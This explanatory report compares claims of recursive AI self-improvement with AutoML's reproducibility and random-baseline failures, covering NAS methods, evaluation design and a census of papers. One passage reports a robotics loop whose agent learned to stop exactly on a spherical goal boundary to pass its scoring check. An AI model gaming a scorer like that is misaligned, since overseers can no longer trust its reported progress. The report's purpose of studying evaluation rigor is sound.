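# Judging claims that AI systems improve themselves: standards drawn from AutoML's reproducibility failures

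## Automated machine learning and claims of self-improvement

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is the use of algorithms to design and tune machine-learning systems, work that engineers otherwise do by trial and error. Its best-known products are neural networks, found by automated search, that matched or beat those designed by experts. Many of those gains shrank when other researchers compared the searches with simpler methods, such as picking designs at random. Recently, developers have built similar searches in which a large language model (LLM) proposes the changes, and they often describe the result as AI that improves itself. These systems are similar enough in structure to AutoML that the checks that exposed its weak results also apply to them.

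### What AutoML automates

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Someone has to choose the network's architecture and hyperparameters before training starts. The architecture is how many layers the network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not change, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights.

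Hyperparameter optimization (HPO) is the automated search for good values of settings such as a model's learning rate. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a good architecture. The two overlap, because a setting such as the number of layers is also part of the architecture, and *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats NAS as a specialized form of HPO. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training script of one small language model. They let one of its learning rates range from 0.005 to 0.2, a penalty on large weights from 0 to 0.5, and the number of layers from 4 to 24. Even five values for each of the 14 settings would give about six billion combinations, and each trial took five minutes on a GPU.

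Either search needs a way to compare candidates. Accuracy on the training data is a poor guide, because a network can do well there by memorizing the examples. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as validation data and choose between candidates by their scores on those. But after thousands of such choices, the winner has been selected partly because it happened to suit that particular validation set. The final figure should therefore come from a third portion, the test data, which plays no part in any choice. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) followed this practice when searching for networks to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained each candidate on 45,000 images, scored it on 5,000 others, and computed a test result only once, for the network that had done best on validation.

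### The three parts of a search

Li and Talwalkar divide an HPO problem into three components. The search space is the set of candidates the search can produce. The search method decides which candidate to try next. The evaluation method scores each candidate. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) use the same division for architectures in their survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, but call the search method the "search strategy" and the evaluation method the "performance estimation strategy".

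*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. Many image networks repeat one small block of layers, called a cell, so a search can design the cell and leave the stacking to a fixed rule. In a cell with four nodes, nodes 1 and 2 are the outputs of the two preceding cells. For node 3, the search picks two inputs from the earlier nodes (it may pick the same one twice) and an operation to apply to each, and the network adds the two results. The five available operations are two sizes of convolution, which slides a small filter across the image; average pooling and max pooling, which summarize each small patch of the image by its mean or its largest value; and the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. Node 4 works the same way but can also take node 3 as an input.

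That description fixes the search space. Node 3 has two possible inputs and five possible operations in each of its two slots, so it has (2 × 5)² = 100 settings. Node 4 has three possible inputs, so it has (3 × 5)² = 225. Together they allow 22,500 cells, counting mirror images separately, and a fifth node would multiply that by 400. The simplest search method draws cells at random. The simplest evaluation method stacks copies of the drawn cell into a network, trains the network from scratch and records its accuracy on the validation images.

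People choose the search space, and the choice matters a great deal. When Pham and colleagues searched over whole 12-layer networks, with six operations per layer and free choice of connections, the space contained about 1.6 × 10²⁹ networks. Searching for cells makes the space far smaller by using human designers' knowledge that repeated blocks work well. Elsken and colleagues note that such prior knowledge makes the search easier but may also keep it from finding anything that goes beyond current human practice.

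### The main families of architecture search

Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to design neural networks. A controller, itself a neural network, specifies each candidate as a sequence of choices: filter height, filter width and number of filters for each layer in turn. The system builds and trains the candidate, and the candidate's validation accuracy R becomes the controller's reward. Each update changes the controller's parameters in proportion to (R − b) · ∇log P(choices), where P is the probability the controller gave to those choices and b is a running average of past accuracies. This makes choices more likely if they led to above-average accuracy and less likely if they led to below-average accuracy. The search trained 12,800 architectures, with 800 networks training on 800 GPUs at any one time. Its best network had a test error of 3.65%,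 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best model of a similar design.

Evolutionary methods do not use a controller. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) began with a population of 100 random architectures. In each cycle, the algorithm drew 25 of them at random, chose the most accurate as a parent, and made one random change to a copy, usually replacing an operation or an input in a cell. It then trained the child, added it to the population, and discarded the oldest member regardless of accuracy. One experiment trained 20,000 models and used 450 GPUs for about seven days.

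Nearly all of that computation goes into training candidates whose weights the search then discards. Weight sharing avoids this by keeping a single set of weights for all candidates. In ENAS, the method of Pham and colleagues, each candidate is part of one large network and uses that network's weights for its operations. The system alternates between training the shared weights on training data and training a controller on validation data. Its searches took less than 16 hours on one GPU, over 1,000 times fewer GPU-hours than the original method. The drawback, which Li and Talwalkar describe as lower fidelity, is that a score with shared weights only roughly estimates how the candidate would perform if trained on its own.

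DARTS replaces the trial of separate candidates with gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains the weights. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, put all the candidate operations at each connection at once and blended their outputs:

ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

Here o runs over eight operations, and the α values set how much each contributes. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error on training data and adjusting the α values to reduce the error on validation data. At the end it keeps only the strongest operations. Liu and colleagues report that the search took a few GPU-days, compared with 2,000 for an earlier reinforcement-learning search and 3,150 for an evolutionary one.

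These families differ in more than one way. Reinforcement learning and evolution are search methods, whereas weight sharing is a way of evaluating candidates, and ENAS combines it with a reinforcement-learning controller much like the original. DARTS searches and evaluates in the same gradient steps. *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023) describes search and evaluation as inherently coupled in "one-shot" methods, the group that includes such designs. A good final network therefore does not show which part of the system produced the result. It might be the search method, or a search space in which most candidates were already good.

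### What now goes by the name of self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, three quarters of them posted in 2026. It defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its own outputs, where some evaluator decides what "better" means. This definition covers very different activities, four of which account for most of the claims relevant to this report.

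Some agents rewrite their own harness but leave the model's weights unchanged. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop, choosing actions and observing their results, and the harness is the code around the model that makes this possible: prompts, tool definitions, memory, search procedures and rules for when to stop. Rewriting a harness is ordinary programming, which LLMs do well. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a well-known example. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another, AIDE², which rewrites an agent that improves code for machine-learning tasks. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their scores, then proposes a rewrite of the best version so far. The new version is tested on a fixed set of tasks, each with a set budget in dollars, and replaces that version only if its average score on hidden data is higher.

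Other systems train a model on its own outputs. In the simplest form, the model writes many worked answers to problems with known solutions, a filter keeps those that reach the right result, and further training on these answers changes the model's weights. STaR is an early method of this type. Self-Rewarding Language Models, another early example, replaces the known solutions with the model's own judgments.

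LLMs can also search for better training code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program for this. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes its loop, in which an LLM edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, reads the validation score and either keeps or reverts the edit. The score, in bits per byte, measures how well the trained model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. The task is so close to AutoML that Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom work on AutoML, could run standard HPO algorithms on it. The 14 hyperparameters above come from Karpathy's script.

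In its broadest use, "self-improvement" means AI doing an AI company's own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

All four have a search space, a search method and an evaluation method. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) explicitly takes these three parts from AutoML. In its system, an LLM called the "meta agent" writes new agents as Python code, tests each on validation questions and adds it to an archive, which it uses when writing the next agent.

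| System | Search space | Search method | Evaluation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS (Zoph and Le) | Layer settings and connections of an image network | Controller network, trained by reward | Validation accuracy |
| Meta agent (Hu and colleagues) | Code of an agent | LLM with an archive of earlier agents | Accuracy on validation questions |
| AIDE² (Srikanth and colleagues) | Code of a research agent | Outer agent that rewrites the best version so far | Average score on hidden data |
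| Training on own outputs | Weights reachable from the model's own answers | Generate, filter, retrain | Known solutions or a model's judgment |
| autoresearch | Anything the training script can become | LLM that edits the script | Bits per byte after five minutes |
| A company's AI research | Any change to code, data or training | AI models and staff together | Experiments, benchmarks and human review |

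The comparison fits best for harnesses and training code, where the loop tries candidates one after another and compares their scores. It fits less well for models that train on their own outputs, since much of that work is ordinary training rather than choosing between finished candidates. In a company, the three parts are spread over many teams, and no one has written down the search space. Code is also a far larger search space than a set of five operations. Hu and colleagues note that a search over programs can in theory reach any agent design, but they gave the meta agent a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions already in place, so here too people did part of the work before the search began.

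### When the improver can change

One real difference from AutoML is that an agent that edits agents' code can, at least in principle, edit the code that does the editing. In NAS, the program that makes the changes is separate from the program being changed. Zoph and Le's controller improves during a search because it learns which choices work better, but it designs image classifiers, which cannot take over the controller's job.

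*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls the procedure that proposes changes the "improver". If the improver becomes more effective, later rounds may bring larger gains than earlier ones, and most of the hopes and fears about self-improvement rest on this possibility. A loop whose improver never changes can still produce an excellent system, as NAS did. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also warn that an improver the system can edit is not necessarily more effective.

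Whether the improver changes depends on how the developers set up the loop, which a system's name does not reliably indicate. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) distinguishes agents that diagnose and patch their own harness from setups in which a separate coding model makes the edits, which developers need when the working agent is small or specialized. AIDE² falls between the two. Srikanth and colleagues consider its loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But throughout the main run, the outer agent that wrote the rewrites was fixed and built by humans, and it ran on a more capable model than the agents it rewrote. The team put one of the discovered agents in the outer role only in a separate experiment. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires a system to use its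 revised self for further improvement as well as for its ordinary tasks. The main run of AIDE² would not meet this definition.

### Why the claims matter in 2026

These distinctions matter outside the field because claims of self-improvement bear on whether to slow AI development. Anthropic forecasts that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Scientific American reported that the company linked it to a higher risk of humans losing control of AI, and that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies joined a public call to slow down, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The same week, Anthropic announced that its model Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's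 model research and development, under human supervision.

The companies announcing recursive self-improvement do not agree on what the term means. Fortune found that some apply it whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that self-improvement in the looser sense has gone on for years, since developers already use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Evidence of such help is easy to find, but it has little bearing on whether a system can build its successor alone.

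## Deciding what is being claimed

Judging a claim of self-improvement starts with stating it precisely enough that an experiment could show it to be false. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had, by its own metrics, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which the company defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human ...". This claim concerns what one model can do. It leaves open whether the model's help makes the next model better at research, which is usually the question in discussions of recursive self-improvement.

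### Five claims and the evidence for them

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues separate five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems. Their classification depends on distinguishing the development score, which a loop uses to decide which changes to keep, from an audit score, which comes from a test the loop doesn't use to make its choices. Ideally, the audit uses held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in choosing changes, settings or saved versions of the system.

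| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence often offered |
|---|---|---|
| Product: the final system is better than the initial one | Higher score on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and an equal budget for both systems | Higher development score; number of accepted changes; held-out tasks scored by a grader that shares the loop's errors |
| Accumulation: gains build up over the rounds | An audit after each round, always on the same tasks | Development score for each round; one audit at the end |
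| Repeatability: the loop works again when rerun | Two or more independent reruns of the whole loop, each with an audit, and the spread between them | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Improver gain: a later improver is better than an earlier one | Both improvers applied to the same starting system with the same budget, then an audit of the results | A better final system; a longer run; an improver that the system is able to edit |
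| Compounding: improver gains themselves grow | Repeated comparisons of that kind over a stated period, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores; a few successful rounds |

A higher development score is weak evidence even for the product claim, because a loop that tries many useless changes will still find some that score higher by chance. Passing many tests is not always enough either. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task, yet the system never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The program that scored reaching movements used a spherical boundary around the goal, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface.

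ECG-RSI, a project on electrocardiograms, shows why a claim that gains accumulate needs testing at every round. Over three rounds, the error rate on the examples that supplied its feedback fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. On seven outside benchmarks, the gain was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round. A single test at the end would have shown a total gain of about 16 points, but not that four fifths of it came in the first round.

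The common mistake in checking repeatability is to test one finished system five times, which measures only how noisy the test is. Running the whole loop five times measures how much the outcome depends on luck during the search. In experiments on MedForge-RSI, a detector of faked medical images, with configurations fixed in advance, the best result from a single run often failed to recur. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to name the quantity they are estimating, such as the average gain or the probability of any gain at all. Two successful runs are not enough to show that a result is reliable.

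Showing an improver gain requires a swap test, a comparison in which only the improver differs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds the condition that the later improver's gain must be positive as well as larger than its predecessor's. Otherwise, an improver that damaged the system slightly less than the one before would count as progress.

Some researchers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for something close to compounding. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps to build a successor that can then make a similar improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. Its criterion for recursive self-improvement is that such gains continue across a sequence of systems. It also points out that progress can speed up in calendar time while each further improvement takes more work, for instance because more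 contributors work in parallel. A company that releases better models at shorter intervals may therefore be putting more work into each improvement, so release dates alone don't show whether its systems are getting better at improving their successors.

### Why the claims are distinct

The evolutionary search of Real and colleagues uses the same rule for making changes from the first network to the last. It can still end with a much better network than it started with. Audits along the way could show accuracy rising, and reruns could find networks about as good. The first three claims could therefore all be true of this search, but it is not recursive, and the claim of an improver gain could not be true because there is no later improver to compare with the earlier one.

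Chen and colleagues note that many useful systems are of this kind. Some writers nevertheless call them recursive self-improvement too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yampolskiy's 2015 scheme, in which "weak" recursive self-improvement, such as architecture search, optimizes performance within a fixed algorithmic framework, while "strong" recursive self-improvement makes the system better at improving. Two papers can therefore both use the phrase correctly by their own definitions but make claims that need different experiments.

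An improver can also get better while the system's progress slows, because a system close to the highest score it can reach has little left to gain. Flat results in later rounds therefore count against accumulation but do not refute an improver gain. Repeatability does not require steady progress either, since a loop might reach about the same final score in every run even if its progress is uneven and differs between runs.

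Other surveys make nearly the same main distinction. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues distinguish structural recursion, where an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, from effective recursion, where that revision also produces better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that showing sustained improvement requires repeated evaluation of successive systems, while attributing gains to a revised improvement mechanism requires a controlled comparison.

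Any written claim should also state the comparator and the scope. The comparator is what the same resources would have achieved without the loop, for example if the initial system had made more attempts and kept the best. The scope is the set of tasks and conditions to which the result applies. Chen and colleagues give the example of HELIX, a paper whose title describes the joint evolution of a model and its harness, although the researchers say in the limitations section that they did not train an updated model. The developers of Frontis-MA1 were more careful, describing their system as a step that does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement. Their evidence is for a better product, which matches that description.

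### How often researchers supply the evidence

Chen and colleagues then counted how often published work contains the evidence each claim needs. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to October 17, 2026. The search returned 173 records, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. They removed surveys, theoretical papers, benchmarks without an improving system of their own, and proposals that nobody had run, which left 114 eligible studies. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving, and the main results concern this group. The other 24 use the idea only as motivation.

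Of the 90 studies, 81 report some test of the final system beyond the development tasks, but only 54 (60%) report a test on tasks that the researchers had not used for any selection. In 14 studies, the researchers also used the test tasks to make choices, such as which saved version to report. In another five, only part of the headline result comes from held-out tasks, and eight do not explain how the test tasks relate to the loop.

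Fair comparisons are less common. Most of the studies include a baseline, a simpler or older method for comparison, and give at least some account of its cost. But only 33 (37%) gave the baseline a matched budget, meaning the same resources as the new method. Only 20 (22%) audited two or more full reruns of the loop. In 66, the researchers ran the loop once or do not say how many times they ran it. Cost is an obvious reason, since a single run may involve training models or thousands of agent attempts.

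The widest gap concerns the improver. Of the 90 studies, 26 include a claim that the improver itself got better, and 23 of those offer a related comparison, nearly always with a favorable result. In only four, the researchers applied an earlier and a later improver to identical starting systems with a matched budget. Three more used identical starting systems but did not state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with a run in which it stayed fixed. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run, but it does not isolate the improver, because the two runs pass through different systems. Nine made some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator instead.

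A low rate here describes what published reports include and does not mean that the systems failed. When a paper does not mention a control, Chen and colleagues record it as absent, not failed. The researchers may have run the control and left it out, or the system might pass if someone ran it now. Experiments that researchers did report count whatever their outcome. Srikanth and colleagues compared two improvers for AIDE² and called the result inconclusive, but the census still counts the comparison.

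### How far to trust the counts

The census used an LLM-based assistant to read each paper and propose an answer to every item in the codebook, with a pointer to the supporting passage. To check these answers, a human coder who had not seen them coded a random sample of 30 studies on 30 items each. The human and AI-assisted answers differed in 177 of 900 cases. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from whom, settled each disagreement from the full text, upholding the human answer in 174 cases and the AI-assisted answer in three.

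Chen and colleagues replaced the sampled answers with the corrected ones, clarified their rules and had all the studies recoded on the affected items, again with AI assistance. Apart from the sample and the improver comparisons, no human checked the individual answers. The remaining errors probably make the field look better than it is. Among the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, 45% used test tasks free of any selection, compared with 60% in the full census; 14% audited reruns, compared with 22%; and 55% had framing that went beyond the tasks tested, compared with 30%. Twenty-two studies are too few to fix these rates precisely, but the 60% figure is better read as a generous estimate.

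The figure of four in 26 is more reliable because an independent coder examined every study with an improver claim. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. Chen and colleagues then applied a stricter rule than either coding had used. It required everything except the improver to be identical at the start, since two systems with equal scores may still differ in how easily they can be improved.

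A search for one phrase also misses similar work under other names. As a check, Chen and colleagues applied the codebook to 20 well-known self-improvement papers that another survey had selected, including STaR and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Nine had tests free of selection, five had audited reruns and four had baselines with a matched budget. Those papers are not a random sample, but reruns and matched budgets are evidently also scarce outside the recent rush of papers with "recursive self-improvement" in the abstract.

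### The same problem in architecture search

Architecture search faced similar scrutiny in 2019, when Li and Talwalkar distinguished two kinds of reproducibility. A result is exactly reproducible if someone else can repeat the reported experiment and get the reported number. It is broadly reproducible to the degree that it is robust, for instance if a fresh run with different random choices comes out about as well. Programs derive their random choices from a starting number called a seed, so reusing the seed repeats the choices if nothing else in the code varies from run to run.

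They examined 12 papers introducing new NAS methods, published at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2018, and looked for four kinds of material. Exact reproducibility requires all four, including the random seeds, but broad reproducibility can be estimated without the seeds.

| Material | Availability in the 12 papers |
|---|---|
| Code for the architecture search | 6 released it |
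| Code to train and evaluate the final network | 7 released it |
| Record of how the researchers tuned the final network | 1 named its method; 2 left the tuning undocumented; 4 had no known tuning; 5 have no entry, for lack of code |
| Random seeds | None of the 7 with code released them |

None of the 12 was exactly reproducible. As with the census, this means that material was missing, and Li and Talwalkar could still approximately reproduce some of the results. Their run of DARTS on CIFAR-10 gave an average test error of 2.78%, against a published 2.76%. They had less success with ENAS on another standard task, predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank collection of text, which is scored by perplexity (lower is better). When they trained the published ENAS architecture with the released code, they could not match the reported perplexity of 56.3. The ENAS researchers later released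 other code and reported that it reproduced their result.

An exactly reproducible result can still be due to luck, because the same seed will reproduce a lucky run every time. Li and Talwalkar published everything needed to repeat their own search method, which reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the text task, just ahead of the published 55.7 for DARTS. When they ran it again with new seeds, they got 56.5, behind both DARTS and ENAS, so the ranking of the methods depended on the seeds. On CIFAR-10, six runs of their method gave average errors between 2.85% and 3.00%, and their headline figure came from the best of the six.

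The repeatability claim in Chen and colleagues' classification therefore corresponds to broad reproducibility, and published NAS work offered little evidence of it. Ten of the 12 papers gave only the performance of the best architecture found, presumably from one search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that matching a published result sometimes took several runs of the same code, so the original researchers may have been lucky. It recommends repeating every method with different seeds where the budget allows, and reporting the average and the spread.

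AutoML researchers later tried to make such checks a condition of publication. Hutter, Guyon and colleagues announced in *Introducing Reproducibility Reviews* that the 2022 AutoML conference would recruit volunteers to install and run the code behind submitted papers. These reviewers would test whether the same seeds gave exactly the same results and whether different seeds gave similar ones. Hutter and colleagues argued that documenting the steps at submission takes authors far less effort than it would take anyone to reconstruct them later, but that authors have little incentive to do so unless acceptance depends on it.

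## Comparing architecture search with random search

A search result can be reproducible even if the search method contributes little to it. If most candidates in a search space are good, almost any way of choosing one will work well. The simplest way to test the method's contribution is to draw candidates at random, evaluate them in the same way and keep the best one for comparison. When researchers did this for neural architecture search in 2019, much of the apparent advantage of several leading methods disappeared.

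### Why random search is hard to beat

Random search looks like a weak opponent because it never learns from its results. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explained why it often does well anyway. Suppose good candidates make up a fraction p of the search space. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, so T independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

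1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

The chance that at least one of 60 random draws lands in the best 5% of a space is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The formula does not include the size of the space, so 60 draws are as likely to succeed among 10²⁹ networks as among a thousand.

Finding a top-5% candidate in 60 random draws only helps if the evaluation then ranks it first. The top 5% may also not be good enough, and random search works less well as good candidates become rarer. A 95% chance of finding one in the best 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws, which few people can run if each draw means training a network.

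Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. A grid wastes trials when only some settings matter. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test three values of each setting, whereas nine random trials test nine. They tuned a small neural network with seven hyperparameters on eight image datasets, and found that only one to four had much effect on any one dataset. Which ones mattered varied between datasets, so nobody could have designed a good grid in advance. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials.

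Bergstra and Bengio's second experiment, on deep belief networks (an older type of multi-layer network) with up to 32 hyperparameters, was less favorable to random search. In an earlier study, they and three colleagues had tuned these hyperparameters by hand with some help from grids, using 41 trials on average. With 128 trials, random search found a better model than the earlier study had on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. Bergstra and Bengio concluded that the best regions of the search space were small and that random draws did not reliably find them. They expected adaptive methods, which use earlier results to choose the next trial, to do better, and proposed random search as the baseline for judging them.

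### Random sampling and random search

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, by Lindauer and Hutter, defines two baselines with similar names. Random sampling returns a single randomly drawn architecture. It takes almost no compute, and its expected score is the average over the search space. Random search draws many architectures, evaluates each and returns the best one found. It should run for as long as the method under test and evaluate candidates in the same way.

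Random sampling shows how much of a result comes from the search space and the training procedure. If one random architecture scores almost as well as the product of a long search, most of that score comes from how people designed the space. Random search adds the benefit of choosing among many random candidates, so any gap between it and a more elaborate method shows how much that method's way of picking candidates contributes. A method can easily beat random sampling and still be no better than random search.

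Early NAS papers often included a random baseline but sampled very few architectures for it. Pham and colleagues trained one random architecture for comparison with ENAS. For comparison with DARTS, Liu and colleagues took the best of eight random architectures on the Penn Treebank text task and the best of 24 on CIFAR-10. By Bergstra and Bengio's formula, eight draws have only a 34% chance of including an architecture from the top 5%.

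### Random search with a realistic budget

Li and Talwalkar ran random search on the same search spaces as DARTS, with about as much compute as they gave DARTS in their own rerun. They also used shortcuts to evaluate candidates, as other methods did. One version used early stopping, which ends training early for weak candidates. It trained each random architecture for one epoch, or one pass through the training data. The best quarter continued to four epochs, the best quarter of those to 16, and so on up to a maximum of 300. Fully training one architecture on the text task took half a GPU-day, but early stopping reduced the average to nine minutes. Two GPU-days were enough to try more than 300 architectures, compared with eight in the earlier baseline. On CIFAR-10, nine GPU-days were enough to try more than 700.

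The other version used weight sharing. For each small batch of training examples, the program drew a random architecture and updated only the weights that architecture used. It then drew new random architectures, 2,000 for text and 5,000 for images, scored them on held-out data using the shared weights, and kept the best. Li and Talwalkar repeated this four times, trained the four winners from scratch, and gave the best one a full final evaluation. This method has no controller and does not use gradients to choose the architecture.

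| Method | Text: perplexity | Text: GPU-days | CIFAR-10: average test error | CIFAR-10: GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline of Liu and colleagues | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search, weight sharing (first run) | 55.5 | 1.25 | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | Unclear | 2.89% (best, not average) | Unclear |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 | 2.76% | 5 |
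| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78% | 10 |

Random search with early stopping roughly matched ENAS. Its perplexity was 56.4 against ENAS's published 56.3, and its best CIFAR-10 error was 2.85% against ENAS's published 2.89%. The 2.85% came from the best of ten training runs of the chosen architecture, which averaged 3.03%. The ENAS figure is also a best result, so the comparison is reasonable, but neither figure shows what a typical run would achieve.

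DARTS still beat random search with early stopping on both tasks, but by much less than its developers had reported against their own random baseline. The gap in perplexity fell from 3.7 points to 0.7, and the gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.53 percentage points to 0.27. The weak baseline had accounted for about four fifths of the published advantage on text and about half of it on images.

On text, random search with weight sharing narrowly beat DARTS, but that lead disappeared in the rerun with new seeds described earlier. The rerun also did slightly worse than early stopping, so there is little evidence that sharing weights helped on this task. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-10, where all six runs with weight sharing beat early stopping, with an average error of 2.92%, although none matched DARTS. On text, a hand-designed network with a perplexity of 54.4 beat every method in the table,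 but it had a special output layer that Li and Talwalkar thought would have improved their own network too.

They traced some of the variation between runs to judging candidates too early. In their rerun of DARTS on CIFAR-10, they trained four candidate architectures from scratch and compared them after 100 and 600 epochs. The candidate ranked first after 100 epochs was last after 600, and the one ranked third became the best. A search that stops training early can therefore discard its best candidate, however it proposes architectures.

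Li and Talwalkar's comparison also has weaknesses. They adjusted the settings of their weight-sharing method over several versions. On CIFAR-10, they used test error to choose among the finalists for both their method and DARTS, so both sets of results are probably slightly too good. Neither problem affects the main finding about early stopping on the text task, where they used default settings and chose using validation data.

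### How good the average architecture is

Li and Talwalkar tested one search space for each task. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, covered eight methods and five image datasets, using random sampling as the baseline. For each method and dataset they trained eight random architectures from the method's own search space. They also ran the search eight times and trained the eight architectures it found, using the same training code as for the random ones. They then calculated the relative improvement:

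RI = 100 × (A_search − A_random) / A_random

Here A_search and A_random are the average test accuracies of the two groups. If the random architectures average 97.00% and the searched ones 97.31%, RI is 0.32. Both groups share a search space and a training procedure, so any difference beyond noise comes from the search.

In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones. In 28 the difference was under 1% in either direction. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, did better than random on all five datasets. CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but fell below the random average on each of the other four. All the methods' developers had tuned their settings on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues suggest that such settings may not carry over to new data. With only eight architectures per group, many of the small differences could be noise.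 Even so, a clear advantage over random selection should have shown up more often.

Yang and colleagues then asked how much of the reported accuracy came from the training recipe, the techniques used to train the final network. They took eight random architectures from the DARTS search space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten different recipes. The simplest recipe trained the networks for 600 epochs with no extras. The fullest trained them for 1,500 epochs, widened them and added several techniques against memorization, such as blanking out part of each training image. The difference in accuracy between these two recipes was more than three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, one of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. A paper that introduces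 a new search method together with a better recipe can therefore report record accuracy even if the search contributes nothing.

Architectures in the DARTS space also have similar accuracy, so a search can gain little. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from this space. The architectures averaged 97.03% accuracy, with a range of 96.18% to 97.56%, so choosing the best one would have gained about half a point over the average. When the researchers replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor set, including large and inefficient convolutions, accuracy changed by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the overall structure, which people had designed, mattered more than the operations the search was choosing between.

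When architectures are this similar, luck has a large effect on which one appears best. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, with different seeds, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and around 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.48. A new seed changed an architecture's accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39, enough to cancel many of the gains reported in NAS papers.

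### Whether shared weights rank architectures correctly

A narrow search space explains why random architectures do well, but not why searches miss the best ones. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) found that one cause is the way many methods score candidates.

Yu and colleagues began with a comparison like that of Yang and colleagues, running each method ten times and training ten random architectures. On the text task, the random architectures averaged a perplexity of 60.13. ENAS was barely better at 59.88, while DARTS (60.61) and NAO (61.99), a method that learns to predict how well an architecture will perform, were worse. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat random sampling by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. They conclude that the methods perform about as well as random selection. This is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, since their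 own significance tests show that the small leads of ENAS and NAO are unlikely to be due to chance.

All three methods use weight sharing, so Yu and colleagues checked whether shared weights rank architectures correctly. They shrank the text search space to 32 architectures and trained each from scratch ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours and gave a reliable ranking. They then trained shared weights for the same 32 architectures, also ten times, and ranked the architectures by their scores with those weights. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged −0.004, so the shared weights contained essentially no information about which architectures were better.

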